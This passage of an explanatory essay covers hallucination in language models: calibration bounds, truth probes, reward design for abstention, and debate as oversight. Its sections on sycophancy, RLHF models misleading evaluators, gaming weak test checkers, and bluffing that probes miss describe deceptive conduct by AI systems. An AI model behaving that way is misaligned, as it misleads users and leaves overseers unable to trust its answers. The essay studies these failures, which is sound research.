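
The size of this slope is $\delta$, so if $\delta$ is not zero, a small change in $s$ would lower the loss. Suppose 60% of the model's output but only 50% of the text falls in $A$. Setting $s$ to 2/3 makes the two shares equal and lowers the loss by about 0.02 nats. A well-trained model should therefore have a small $\delta$, provided its network can approximate this rescaling. This is a good reason to expect calibration, but it doesn't prove that any particular model is calibrated.

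The bound that Kalai and colleagues derive applies to any model fitted to the distribution of text, however it generates its output. They therefore think hallucination has a more fundamental cause than the popular explanation, which is that a model producing one token at a time can begin a sentence that has no true ending and then has to finish it.

### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues showed roughly how large the error must be for facts that follow no pattern. Birthdays are an example, because knowing a thousand people's birthdays does not help predict the next person's. The error depends on the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by the number $N$ of training examples.

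The idea goes back to Alan Turing, who found a way to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. If a birdwatcher has recorded 100 birds, and 20 of them belong to species she has seen only once, the chance that her next bird belongs to a new species is about 20%. The method works because one-off sightings are common when many species remain unseen.

Suppose the training data contain 100 million statements of people's birthdays, and 20 million of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, a singleton rate of 0.2. By Turing's estimate, about 20% of further birthday statements from the same source would be about people whose birthdays the data never gave. If users ask about people in the same proportions, the same is true of about 20% of their questions. A calibrated model that names a date for each of these people will be wrong 364 times in 365, which gives an overall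 error rate of $0.2 \times 364/365 \approx 0.1995$.

The number of people whose birthdays appear once in the training data matters only because it indicates how many other people's birthdays are missing. The theorem predicts errors about the missing birthdays, not about those that appear once, which the model may have memorised perfectly.

The full statement has correction terms. With a probability of at least 99%,

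$$\text{err} \ge \text{sr} - \delta - \frac{2}{m} - \frac{6\ln N + 35}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $\text{sr}$ is the singleton rate and $m$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any of the questions has, 364 for birthdays. With 100 million statements, the guaranteed minimum is $0.2 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.18$, less $\delta$. With only one million, the last term grows to 0.118 and the guarantee drops to about 0.08. "At least about 20%" is therefore a fair summary for very large collections of text. Kalai and colleagues also proved that some calibrated algorithm gets down to roughly the singleton rate, so the bound is close to the best possible.

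This result does not cover some notorious hallucinations. Kalai and Vempala point out that a published article is usually listed in many places, such as its author's own page and several indexes, so there is no statistical reason for a base model to invent references. There is also none for it to make arithmetic errors, because it can learn the rule. But if half of the small facts about who ate what appear only once in the training data, a calibrated model should get about half of those small facts wrong.

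When an error isn't statistically unavoidable, the model may be poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3, asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", answered 2 or 3 in each of ten trials. It receives the word as a few tokens rather than as individual letters. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its working before it answers, spelled out the word and correctly counted one D. Kalai and colleagues assume that the two models had similar training data. If so, both had the information needed to answer, and R1 is the better model for this task.

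In 2025 Miranda Miao and Michael Kearns tested the link between calibration and hallucination. They made models less calibrated by repeating some of the training examples, and the models hallucinated less, as the theory predicts.

Kalai and colleagues limit their result to calibrated base models. It sets no minimum error rate for a finished assistant, because a system that abstains can avoid error altogether. Grading that gives no credit for abstaining is a large part of why assistants still guess after post-training. The analysis treats every response as right, wrong or an abstention, so a biography with one false date counts the same as one that is false throughout. It also leaves out questions whose meaning depends on something the user has not said. Their lower bound on errors is conservative because it assumes error-free training text, while real training data contain errors that a model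 can also copy.

A calibrated model that lacks a fact gives every possible answer a low probability, which is a sign that the fact is missing. This sign may be absent when the model has copied a myth, because it may give the myth a high probability.

### Avoiding error and keeping breadth

Since a model can avoid error by saying very little, theorists have studied how much it can produce without producing anything invalid.

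In 2024, Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan set up the problem as a game. An adversary secretly chooses a "language", meaning an infinite set of valid strings, from a list that the learner knows, and reveals its members one at a time. After each example, the learner must produce a valid string that has not yet appeared. Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that for every countable list, some algorithm eventually stops making mistakes. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) explains that this was surprising because mathematicians had known for decades that in most cases no learner can work out from such examples which language the adversary chose. But the algorithm becomes reliable by restricting itself to an ever narrower part of the language.

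Kalavasis and colleagues proved that for most collections of languages, no next-token generator can eventually produce every unseen valid string while producing no invalid ones. Such a generator could be used to identify the language the adversary had chosen, which older results show is impossible for these collections.

An invented example shows where the conflict comes from. Suppose that either all whole numbers are valid or all but one are, and a learner is not told which. It sees valid numbers one at a time. If it always names a number just above the largest it has seen, it will eventually pass any invalid number and make no more mistakes, but it will then never name the smaller valid numbers it has not yet seen. If it can name any number it has not seen, it covers every valid number but may keep naming an invalid one forever, because the examples alone do not distinguish an invalid number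 from a valid one that has not come up yet.

One negative example, a statement that a particular number is invalid, would settle the matter. Kalavasis and colleagues proved that a learner given negative examples can achieve full breadth without error for every countable collection. They suggest that feedback in post-training could serve as negative examples.

Later work softens the result by relaxing the strict demand for full breadth. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, report a finding by Kleinberg and Wei that, for every countable collection of languages, some algorithm stops making errors and still covers half of the language, under a precise definition of density. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary's own examples may make up the other half.

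Panigrahi and colleagues studied algorithms that keep making errors at a limited rate. They observe that an algorithm can lower its error rate by repeating correct statements, so a low rate over time does not imply that few of its distinct statements are false. Any measurement of a chat assistant that counts easy questions many times has the same problem.

These theorems describe learning from unlimited data against an adversary, and they give no error rate for any real model. They are useful here because they trace the conflict between breadth and avoiding errors to a learner seeing only valid examples and never being told what is invalid. Pretraining is mostly like this, although some pages contain corrections of common false claims.

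### Whether a text predictor represents truth

If a base model has information about which statements are true, later training may be able to make use of it. The model's probabilities are one possible source of evidence for such information. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) charted the model's calibration on multiple-choice exam questions. Among answers to which the base model gave a particular probability, the share that were right matched that probability almost exactly, with an average gap of 0.007. After reinforcement learning, the gap was 0.074. Kalai and Vempala reprint the chart and interpret it as showing the trade-off they would expect, in which post-training lowers the hallucination rate but worsens calibration.

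A model can become less well calibrated without losing information about which answers are likely to be correct. In 2022, Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that a model trained on human feedback looked badly calibrated, but that raising the temperature mostly fixed this. A higher temperature makes the probabilities less extreme without changing their order, so the training had mainly made the model overconfident.

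So a base model has information about which exam answers are correct. This does not mean it represents truth as such, because when an exam paper includes its answers, the correct answer is also the likely next text. On questions like those in TruthfulQA, however, the likely answer is often a myth.

Other researchers look at a model's activations, the numbers that its network computes while processing a text. A probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers and predicts something about the text, in this case whether a statement is true. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), Collin Burns and colleagues described a probe that needs no examples labelled true or false. They turned each question into a pair of statements, one with the answer "yes" and one with "no". They then looked for a direction in the activations that gives the pair probabilities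 $p^+$ and $p^-$ with the smallest possible value of

$$\bigl(p^+ - (1 - p^-)\bigr)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when either probability is close to 0, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every statement. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the probe was 4% more accurate on average than the models' own answers. It also stayed accurate when the prompt led a model to answer wrongly.

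In *The Geometry of Truth*, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark (2023) tested Llama 2, a family of models from Meta, on simple true and false statements, such as ones about which country a city is in. A single direction in the models' activations largely separated the true statements from the false ones, and probes trained on one kind of statement often worked on another. Marks and Tegmark included negated sentences because the likelier text in them is often false. After "Paris is not in", for example, "France" is probably a more likely word than "Japan", so a probe that only detected likely text would fail on such sentences.

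Marks and Tegmark also changed the activations along this direction, and the model then treated false statements as true and true ones as false. This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy, which could come from information that the model never uses.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), Ben Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann objected to earlier probes. When they trained probes on plain statements and tested them on similar statements with a "not" added, the probes often did no better than chance. Their more basic objection is that many other properties coincide with truth on any set of examples. Most true statements in a test set are also widely believed, and most would fit in an encyclopedia, so a probe could be detecting either of those properties instead. The method of Burns and colleagues has the same problem, because its two conditions hold for any property that a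 statement has exactly when its negation lacks it. Levinstein and Herrmann left open whether models have beliefs. They thought that tracking the truth might well help a model predict text, but that whether a given model does so is an empirical question.

Later experiments support part of the objection and answer part of it. In 2023, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind added irrelevant words to the statements, and the unsupervised probe often learned to detect those words instead of the truth. Lennart Bürger and colleagues reported in 2024 that activations contain one direction for truth and another that reverses when a sentence is negated. A probe trained only on affirmative sentences mixes the two. Training on both affirmative and negated sentences largely fixes this, but finding out whether a probe detects truth or common belief still requires testing it on statements where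 the two differ.

In 2025 Zorik Gekhman and colleagues compared the factual information encoded in three open-weight models with what appears in their output. For each question, they paired right answers with wrong ones and measured how often each scoring method ranked the right answer higher. A probe did better than the model's own output probabilities, with an average relative gap of 40%. In some cases the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one, though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. The probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions, so its scores don't depend only on what the model encodes, but those labels are very unlikely to have supplied the missing facts.

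### Facts a model has and does not use

Researchers can also test for unused knowledge without looking inside a model. In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (July 2026) published questions about pairs of scientists with similar careers. Each question gives a description that broadly fits both, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which scientist it describes. The team switched off web search and separately asked the models about the deciding fact for each scientist, to see whether a wrong choice came from lacking the facts.

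GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 answered 2,925 of these questions, each with less and with more reasoning before the answer. Error rates ranged from 2.5% to 37.2%. Depending on the model and reasoning level, between 36% and 80% of the errors occurred when the model had answered both separate questions correctly, and at most 5.5% occurred when it had answered both incorrectly. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight combinations of model and reasoning level produced no errors.

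More reasoning reduced Claude's error rate from 23.9% to 6.2% and DeepSeek's from 37.2% to 10.6%. It helped GPT-5.2 only slightly and made Gemini slightly worse. Gemini helped write the questions, so its low error rates are weak evidence of how it compares with the others.

Hu and colleagues attribute the errors to prior associations, meaning what training has made likely before the model processes the prompt. For example, a strong association between a name and an award can outweigh the one fact that should decide the answer. They support this explanation with a theorem, but it assumes that the prompt does not change the relative likelihood of the two candidate answers, which is close to assuming the conclusion.

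Hu and colleagues' own test also contradicts the simplest form of their explanation, that models favor the more famous candidate. The wrong candidate was more famous in 61% of the questions, yet the models made fewer errors on those questions. Hu and colleagues conclude that the associations must be more specific than fame, but acknowledge that they could not examine the training data to check. Their evidence that models fail to use facts they have is much stronger than their explanation of why.

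The same paper reports similar failures on everyday questions, such as whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. Many models recommend walking, presumably because people usually walk short distances, but the car has to be there. On 500 such scenarios, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek. The prompt contains the information needed to answer correctly, and these models very probably encode the fact that washing a car requires the car.

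Even if the model has the facts, a probe may not catch the error. Hu and colleagues tested several detectors on the scientist questions with a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. They scored each detector by how often it ranks a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Three detectors that use activations scored between 0.57 and 0.66. Detectors based on uncertainty, including several that look for disagreement among repeated answers, scored between 0.53 and 0.58, because the model was often confidently wrong. A checker with access to both scientists' full profiles reached 0.99. So the success of probes on simple statements about cities does not carry over to questions where the model has to compare several facts.

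Depending on the question, a model may therefore state a falsehood because it lacks the knowledge or because it fails to state what it has learned. If the training data never gave a stranger's birthday, no probe or further training on the same data can recover it. The model has to look it up or abstain, and the calibration of base models suggests that they carry much of the information needed to decide when to do so. For common myths, the model often has the knowledge. Web text contains corrections along with the myths, and models with post-training score well above base models of similar general ability. Missing knowledge can explain only some of the errors on the scientist and car-wash questions.

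Premise 3 is correct that matching human text produces falsehoods, but that is no reason to think that the truth was absent from the text or that the model failed to learn it. For copied myths and unused facts, later training can draw on truths the model has already learned, provided that the training rewards the true answer over the likely one.

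## Rewarding approval and rewarding checked answers

The fourth premise of the pessimistic argument is that later training only partly removes inherited falsehood. How much it removes depends largely on which answers developers reward. They can reward answers that people approve of, which is possible for almost any question, or answers that a checker accepts, which is possible only where someone can build a checker.

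### How approval becomes a score

People can't read every response that needs a score, which is why reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a second model, the reward model, to predict their preferences. It gives each response a number $r$, and developers usually fit these numbers to raters' choices between two responses, A and B, with the formula

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

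If raters choose A 60% of the time, the best fit is a gap of $r_A - r_B = \ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$.

The language model then learns to write responses with a high $r$. Developers add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, partly because the reward model is unreliable on text unlike anything the raters saw. If $\pi_0(y)$ is the probability that the starting model gives to response $y$, and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty, the ideal result of this training is

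$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B, the starting model writes A and B equally often, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Training multiplies the odds of A by $(0.6/0.4)^{10} \approx 58$, so the trained model writes A about 98% of the time. The model then errs much less often than the raters if A is true, but if A is a myth that most raters believe, it writes the true answer only about 2% of the time.

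In early results, training on human approval mostly made models more truthful. In 2022 Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI made InstructGPT by training GPT-3 on responses that people had written, and then on people's rankings of its own responses. On TruthfulQA, InstructGPT gave answers that were both true and informative about twice as often as GPT-3. On tasks such as summarising, where a response should contain only information from the prompt, it added invented information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Truthfulness improved even though OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first when they produced the training data.

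Kalai and colleagues also list common misconceptions and conspiracy theories among the errors that post-training reduces. Rewarding approval works against a myth like the one about the Great Wall because many raters know it is false or can check in a minute. It should work less well where raters want the false answer to be true or can't tell that it is false.

### Sycophancy

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), found it in five assistants trained with human feedback. One of them, Claude 1.3, wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions when the user challenged its answer.

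To see whether human feedback contributed, Sharma and colleagues analysed preference data that Anthropic had collected to make its models more helpful. They fitted a statistical model to predict which of two responses a rater would choose, using 23 features such as whether a response matched the user's beliefs. The model correctly predicted 71.3% of the choices that were not used to fit it, about as accurate as a reward model with 52 billion parameters. Other features being equal, raters favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs.

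Later work makes this effect look smaller and less uniform. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes a study by Cheng and colleagues that found only slightly more sycophancy in preferred responses than in rejected ones across four datasets. The paper's own analysis of three datasets accounted for whether the user's claim was valid. It found that preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but the largest differences often came where agreeing with the user was appropriate.

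Training can amplify even a small tilt in the data. With the invented settings above, a preference of 52% to 48% would lead the model to give the favoured answer 69% of the time. It is harder to say whether this happens in practice. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) notes that most of the evidence is observational, and that it often doesn't separate the effect of the learned reward from that of the algorithm that optimises for it.

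Preference data may not be the main source of sycophancy either. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) scored training examples by how strongly they aligned with a direction in the model's activations that the researchers associated with sycophancy. The supervised fine-tuning examples scored about as high as the preference data, which scored higher for only one of the three models tested, OLMo 3. Better raters would remove only some of the pressure toward sycophancy, because developers also train models to imitate sycophantic responses.

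### The GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that unintentionally made the model markedly sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

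OpenAI combines many rewards in training, including ones for correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the response. The update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the new reward.

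The tests before release had the same weakness as the new reward. A company that both trains and tests a model for approval can easily mistake a more ingratiating model for a better one. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and the automated evaluations generally looked good. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update because users had responded well.

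Silver and Sutton's objection to ratings given before anyone has acted on an answer applies here too, since a user may be pleased to hear that a business plan is brilliant and learn a year later that it wasn't. But this level of sycophancy was avoidable, because the earlier version that OpenAI quickly restored was more balanced, even though OpenAI had also trained it partly on human preferences.

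### Convincing people without being right

Some raters can't judge whether an answer is correct even when they try hard. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested what training does in that situation. They distinguish an answer's correctness, a person's judgement of it, and the reward model's score, which imitates that judgement. Training directly increases only the score.

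In Wen and colleagues' reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage and wrote an argument for its choice. Human evaluators could consult the passage, but it was about 5,000 tokens long, and most people can't read that much in the three minutes they were given. In the programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run it on their own tests. The researchers paid evaluators more for correct judgements in both tasks.

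| Reward used in training | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: model of people's judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: model of general chat preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: passing the two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. Before training, the reading model often contradicted itself or offered irrelevant evidence for a wrong answer. After training, its arguments were more consistent and its invented statistics were more convincing. The trained programming model wrote tangled, hard-to-read code that passed the few tests evaluators tended to write.

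When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the model became more correct and misled people far less. If the experiments were sound, the flawed reward would be the likely cause of the misleading answers. But in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the code and reported major bugs that made the set-up unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. They corrected one experiment and found no evidence for the original claims.

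Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. The incentive arises because the reward depends on human judgement, which can be wrong. But Wen and colleagues' figures are poor evidence of how strongly models respond to this incentive in ordinary training.

Their programming experiment also had no human ratings in the reward. It used a weak checker, which gave a program the full reward for passing the two easiest of an average of 34 tests. A checker keeps raters' preferences out of the reward, but it can reward a program only for the qualities it tests.

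### Scoring a checked answer

For a sum or a trivia question with a known answer, a checker can score a language model's answer, much as a game of Go ends in a win or a loss. GRPO, a common algorithm for training on these scores, has the model write a group of answers to the same question, often eight. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average. The standard version also divides this by the spread of scores within the group. Training then makes each answer more or less probable in proportion to its advantage. This is essentially the rule that AlphaGo used in self-play, with the advantage in place of the game result $z$.

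A finished game of Go is won or lost, but a model can also answer a question with "I don't know". Developers have to choose a score for that response, and their choice determines whether guessing scores better on average. The table gives the average score from guessing for a model that is 30% confident in its best answer.

| Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Average score from guessing | Better choice |
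|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | guess |
| +1 | −1 | −1 | −0.4 | guess |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | −0.4 | abstain |
| +1 | −3 | 0 | −1.8 | abstain |

In the second row, guessing loses 0.4 points on average but abstaining loses a whole point, so the model should still guess. A penalty for wrong answers doesn't discourage guessing if abstaining carries the same penalty. Kalai and colleagues prove that when grading gives 1 to right answers and 0 to everything else, abstaining is never the best response, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer.

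They propose telling the model how confident it should be before it answers. If the question states a threshold $t$, a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right can then expect to score

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p - t}{1 - t}$$

This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$. A threshold of 0.5 needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 needs 3, and a threshold of 0.9 needs 9. (The September 2025 version of the paper prints 2 for the threshold of 0.75, but a penalty of 2 makes guessing worthwhile from two thirds upwards.)

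Several exams for people, including the Indian JEE and older versions of the American SAT, have deducted marks for wrong answers in a similar way. Kalai and colleagues want each question to state the threshold because how cautious a model should be depends on its use. If a test doesn't state its penalty, a model that answers readily may do best when the penalty is small, and a more cautious one when it is large. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do best at every penalty by adjusting how readily it answers.

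Kalai and colleagues also looked at how ten popular benchmarks treat abstention. Nine gave it no credit. The other, WildBench, gave it some, but under its scoring guide "I don't know" could still score lower than a fair answer with invented facts in it. They argue that adding more tests for hallucination won't help much while the best-known tests reward guessing, because developers want to do well on those. This is a plausible account of developers' incentives, and it applies to models with web search too, since a search can fail. But they did not test whether changing the grading changes what a model does.

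### What happens when abstaining costs nothing

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained models with GRPO under two scoring rules that differ only in how they treat abstention. Both rules give +1 for a right answer and −1 for a wrong one. The binary reward also gives −1 for abstaining, while the ternary reward gives 0.

If a group contains one abstention and the rest of its responses are wrong answers, the binary reward gives every response −1, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The ternary reward scores the abstention above the group's average, which makes abstaining more probable. If a group includes a right answer, the binary reward makes abstaining less probable. The binary reward can therefore only reduce abstention, which fell to almost nothing in the experiments.

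The results below are averages over four collections of factual questions, which Llama 3.1 8B answered from memory. The last two columns are calculated from the others.

| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Right, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None, only a prompt | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| Ternary reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

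The binary reward made the model more accurate but less truthful. In effect, it replaced abstentions with guesses, slightly under a third of which were right. The ternary reward cut wrong answers by more than half and lowered the share of right answers by about one percentage point compared with prompting.

Wei and colleagues also gave the models retrieved documents to read. With only a prompt, Llama then answered 37.7% of questions correctly and 54.1% wrongly. After training with the binary reward, it answered 52.2% correctly and 47.7% wrongly, and with the ternary reward, 44.4% correctly and 18.8% wrongly. The ternary reward therefore did better than prompting on both measures, but a developer who cared only about accuracy would still choose the binary reward.

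This is good evidence that much of the guessing comes from training that treats abstention as failure, and that a different score can remove much of it. The ternary reward mostly taught Llama when to abstain, using whatever information the model had about its own uncertainty, and taught it few new facts. A model can still be confident about something false, as the remaining 20.5% of wrong answers suggest, and a reward for abstaining helps only if the model can learn to recognise such cases.

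The ternary reward can also make a model abstain too often. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, trained the same Llama model on Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. With the binary reward, it answered 56.3% of questions correctly and 43.7% wrongly. With the ternary reward, it answered 34.9% correctly and 11.5% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. They explain that, early in training, many groups contain only wrong answers and abstentions, and that these groups push the model towards abstaining before it has learned to find more right answers. Some runs ended with the model abstaining on every question.

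Their remedy penalises abstention whenever at least one answer in the group is right, and rewards it only when none is. After a first stage that encouraged answering, the model trained this way answered 42.7% of questions correctly and 16.7% incorrectly. It was more useful than with the plain ternary reward, but it also stated more falsehoods. A likely reason is that a single lucky guess is counted as knowledge. A model with a one-in-five chance on a question will get at least one answer right in 83% of groups of eight, and in those groups abstaining scores no better than a wrong answer.

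A small change in the score can also have a large effect. Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, kept +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers and varied the reward for abstaining, $a$. Guessing then pays when the model's confidence is above $(1+a)/2$. They tested a small IBM model, Granite 3.3 2B, on questions from medical entrance exams:

| Reward for abstaining | Confidence at which guessing pays | Share of questions on which Granite abstained |
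|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 100% |

Before training, Granite was right on about 48% of the questions it chose to answer. Its behaviour flipped as the required confidence passed that figure, which suggests that it tracked its overall success rate better than its chance on any one question. The somewhat larger Qwen-3-4B did better. With a reward of 0.3, it abstained on 41% of the questions and was right on about 82% of those it answered, up from about 71%. The test had only about 100 questions, so these figures are rough.

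Jha and colleagues also tried Granite on hard mathematics, where it almost never wrote "I don't know" before training. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only responses a model produces, and the abstention reward alone had no effect. Fine-tuning the model on examples of abstention before reinforcement learning made it abstain, but its accuracy fell.

### Bluffs that no checker can catch

Some checkers can confirm one verdict but not its opposite. For example, a single input that makes a program fail proves that the program has a bug, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that it has none. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied how reinforcement learning with such a checker affects a model.

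In their programming task, a model reads a Python function and answers either "buggy", with an input on which the function should fail, or "correct". For "buggy", the model receives a reward of $r$ if the input exposes a bug and nothing if it doesn't. For "correct", it receives $b$ without any check, so it can bluff by answering "correct" on a buggy program and still receive $b$.

If the model finds a working input with probability $p$, an honest attempt earns $pr$ on average and the bluff earns $b$. Honesty should therefore survive when

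$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

If both verdicts are worth 1 point, a model that succeeds 60% of the time will learn to bluff, because honesty earns an average of 0.6 points and bluffing earns 1. The honest verdict would have to be worth more than 1.67 points for honesty to earn more.

Bottman and Oblomkov tested this prediction in seven conditions, using logic puzzles, code and school mathematics. In the puzzles, the model had to say whether a conclusion followed from given facts and rules. They counted honesty as collapsed if the model gave the honest verdict on at most 20% of the relevant test items. Here $p$ is the success rate before reinforcement learning. No run with $pr/b$ above 1 ended in collapse, but in six of the seven conditions, runs with $pr/b$ far enough below 1 did.

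When $pr/b$ was just below 1, the outcome depended on whether the model improved in time. In one version of the puzzles, with $pr/b$ at 0.95, all four runs first became much less honest, then recovered to between 68% and 85% honesty. The success rate of their honest attempts had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, enough to make honesty the better-rewarded choice. Bottman and Oblomkov also replaced the checker with a lottery that rewarded honest verdicts at random, at the rate the starting model would have earned rewards from the checker. Honesty collapsed in every lottery run below 1. The average reward was the same at the start, but the lottery did not reward the model for getting better at finding valid proofs.

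Greatly increasing the reward for the honest verdict creates a different falsehood, in which models call correct programs buggy. When $pr/b$ was 3, two code models recognised only 45% and 52% of correct programs as correct after 100 steps of reinforcement learning, down from 80% and 74% beforehand. When the ratio was 2, they still recognised 79% and 78%. Training the models to call faulty programs buggy more often also made them call correct programs buggy more often, because they had not fully learned to distinguish the two.

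If a checker can confirm both verdicts, developers can avoid the problem by rewarding a verdict only when the model proves it. This was possible with the puzzles, since a model could prove either that a conclusion followed or that it didn't, and models trained that way stayed at least 90% honest. Bottman and Oblomkov had deliberately left one verdict unchecked to imitate the situation with code.

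They also tested whether the bluffing models still represented which conclusions followed. Before reinforcement learning, they fitted a probe to predict this from the model's activations, and they later applied the same probe to ten models whose honesty had collapsed. Given one conclusion that followed and one that didn't, the probe still scored the one that followed higher between 92% and 99% of the time. So the models had stopped reporting a distinction that they still represented. But with its original cutoff, the probe mislabelled between 55% and 98% of the conclusions that didn't follow, so a developer relying on that cutoff would have missed much of the dishonesty.

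Wen and colleagues had less success with their probe. It was almost perfect at detecting flaws that researchers had deliberately trained another model to insert, but little better than chance at finding the wrong programs in their own experiment. They had built it from statements about whether an AI is helpful, while Bottman and Oblomkov fitted theirs on the puzzles themselves. A developer who doesn't know in advance which subject a model will bluff about is closer to Wen and colleagues' position.

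The models in *Honesty Is a Race* had at most 3.8 billion parameters, training lasted no more than 200 steps, and many of the thresholds come from a single run each, so the exact ratios may not hold for larger systems. The basic comparison is more general because it requires only that one claim be safe to make and the other risky.

### Questions without a checker

People often ask assistants questions that have no answer key, such as what caused a war or where a legal argument is weak. Developers can ask another language model to grade the responses, but a model that can't verify a claim has the same problem as a human rater who can't. Kalai and colleagues note that language model graders sometimes accept wrong answers even in mathematics.

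In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, all then at OpenAI, proposed handling such questions through debate, a game in which two copies of a model argue for opposing answers and a human judge picks the winner. As in Go, one side's gain is the other's loss, and the models can train by playing against themselves. Irving and colleagues hoped that lying would be harder than refuting a lie. A debater who invents a statistic risks losing when the opponent points this out, and the judge has to settle only that point instead of the whole question.

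"AI safety via debate" supports the use of debate with a result from complexity theory. A judge with limited time can check a single adviser's answer to any problem in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify. If two debaters play perfectly, the same judge can reach the right answer to any problem in PSPACE, a class that most theorists think is much larger. Because the result assumes perfect play and a judge who never makes a mistake about the final point, it gives a reason to try debate but doesn't show how well people would do.

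The first experiment used images of handwritten digits and no language. The judge was a small network that saw only six pixels of each image. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one, the judge was right 88.9% of the time, compared with 59.4% when the pixels were random.

Debate experiments with language have mostly used the same reading questions as Wen and colleagues, with judges who couldn't read the whole passage. Alicia Parrish and colleagues found in 2022 that very short debates did not help people answer. In 2023 Julian Michael and colleagues compared longer debates between people with a single adviser who argued for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right 84% of the time with debate and 74% with the adviser.

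In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues used language models as debaters. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, compared with 60% when they had neither the passage nor any arguments. When the judges were language models, the figures were 76% and 48%. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. In Wen and colleagues' experiments, more persuasive arguments made people less accurate, probably in part because nobody argued for the other answer.

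Khan and colleagues made their debaters more persuasive mainly by selecting the best of several arguments. In 2024, Samuel Arnesen and colleagues instead trained debaters to win through self-play. A language model judging the debates became more accurate as a result, but it did not improve when single advisers were trained in the same way. This is the closest anyone has come so far to applying AlphaZero's method to disputed claims, though the questions still came from the same reading test.

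In the same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested a wider range of tasks, with weaker language models judging stronger ones. Debate did better than a single adviser on every task. It also did better than a judge answering alone when the debaters could read something the judge couldn't, but the results on other tasks, including mathematics, were mixed.

The reading test also suits debate unusually well. Debaters in Khan and colleagues' experiment could quote the passage, and software marked each quotation that appeared in it, so part of the argument could be checked exactly. Two models debating the causes of a war could each quote real historians who disagree, and confirming the quotations would not show which historian was right.

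Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described a deeper problem in 2020, in which a dishonest debater builds a long argument containing a mistake that neither side can find. The honest debater may know that the conclusion is false but have no specific step to attack. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a modified debate game that should defeat such arguments. Their proof depends on assumptions about how stable the arguments are under small errors, and nobody knows how often real disputes satisfy those assumptions.

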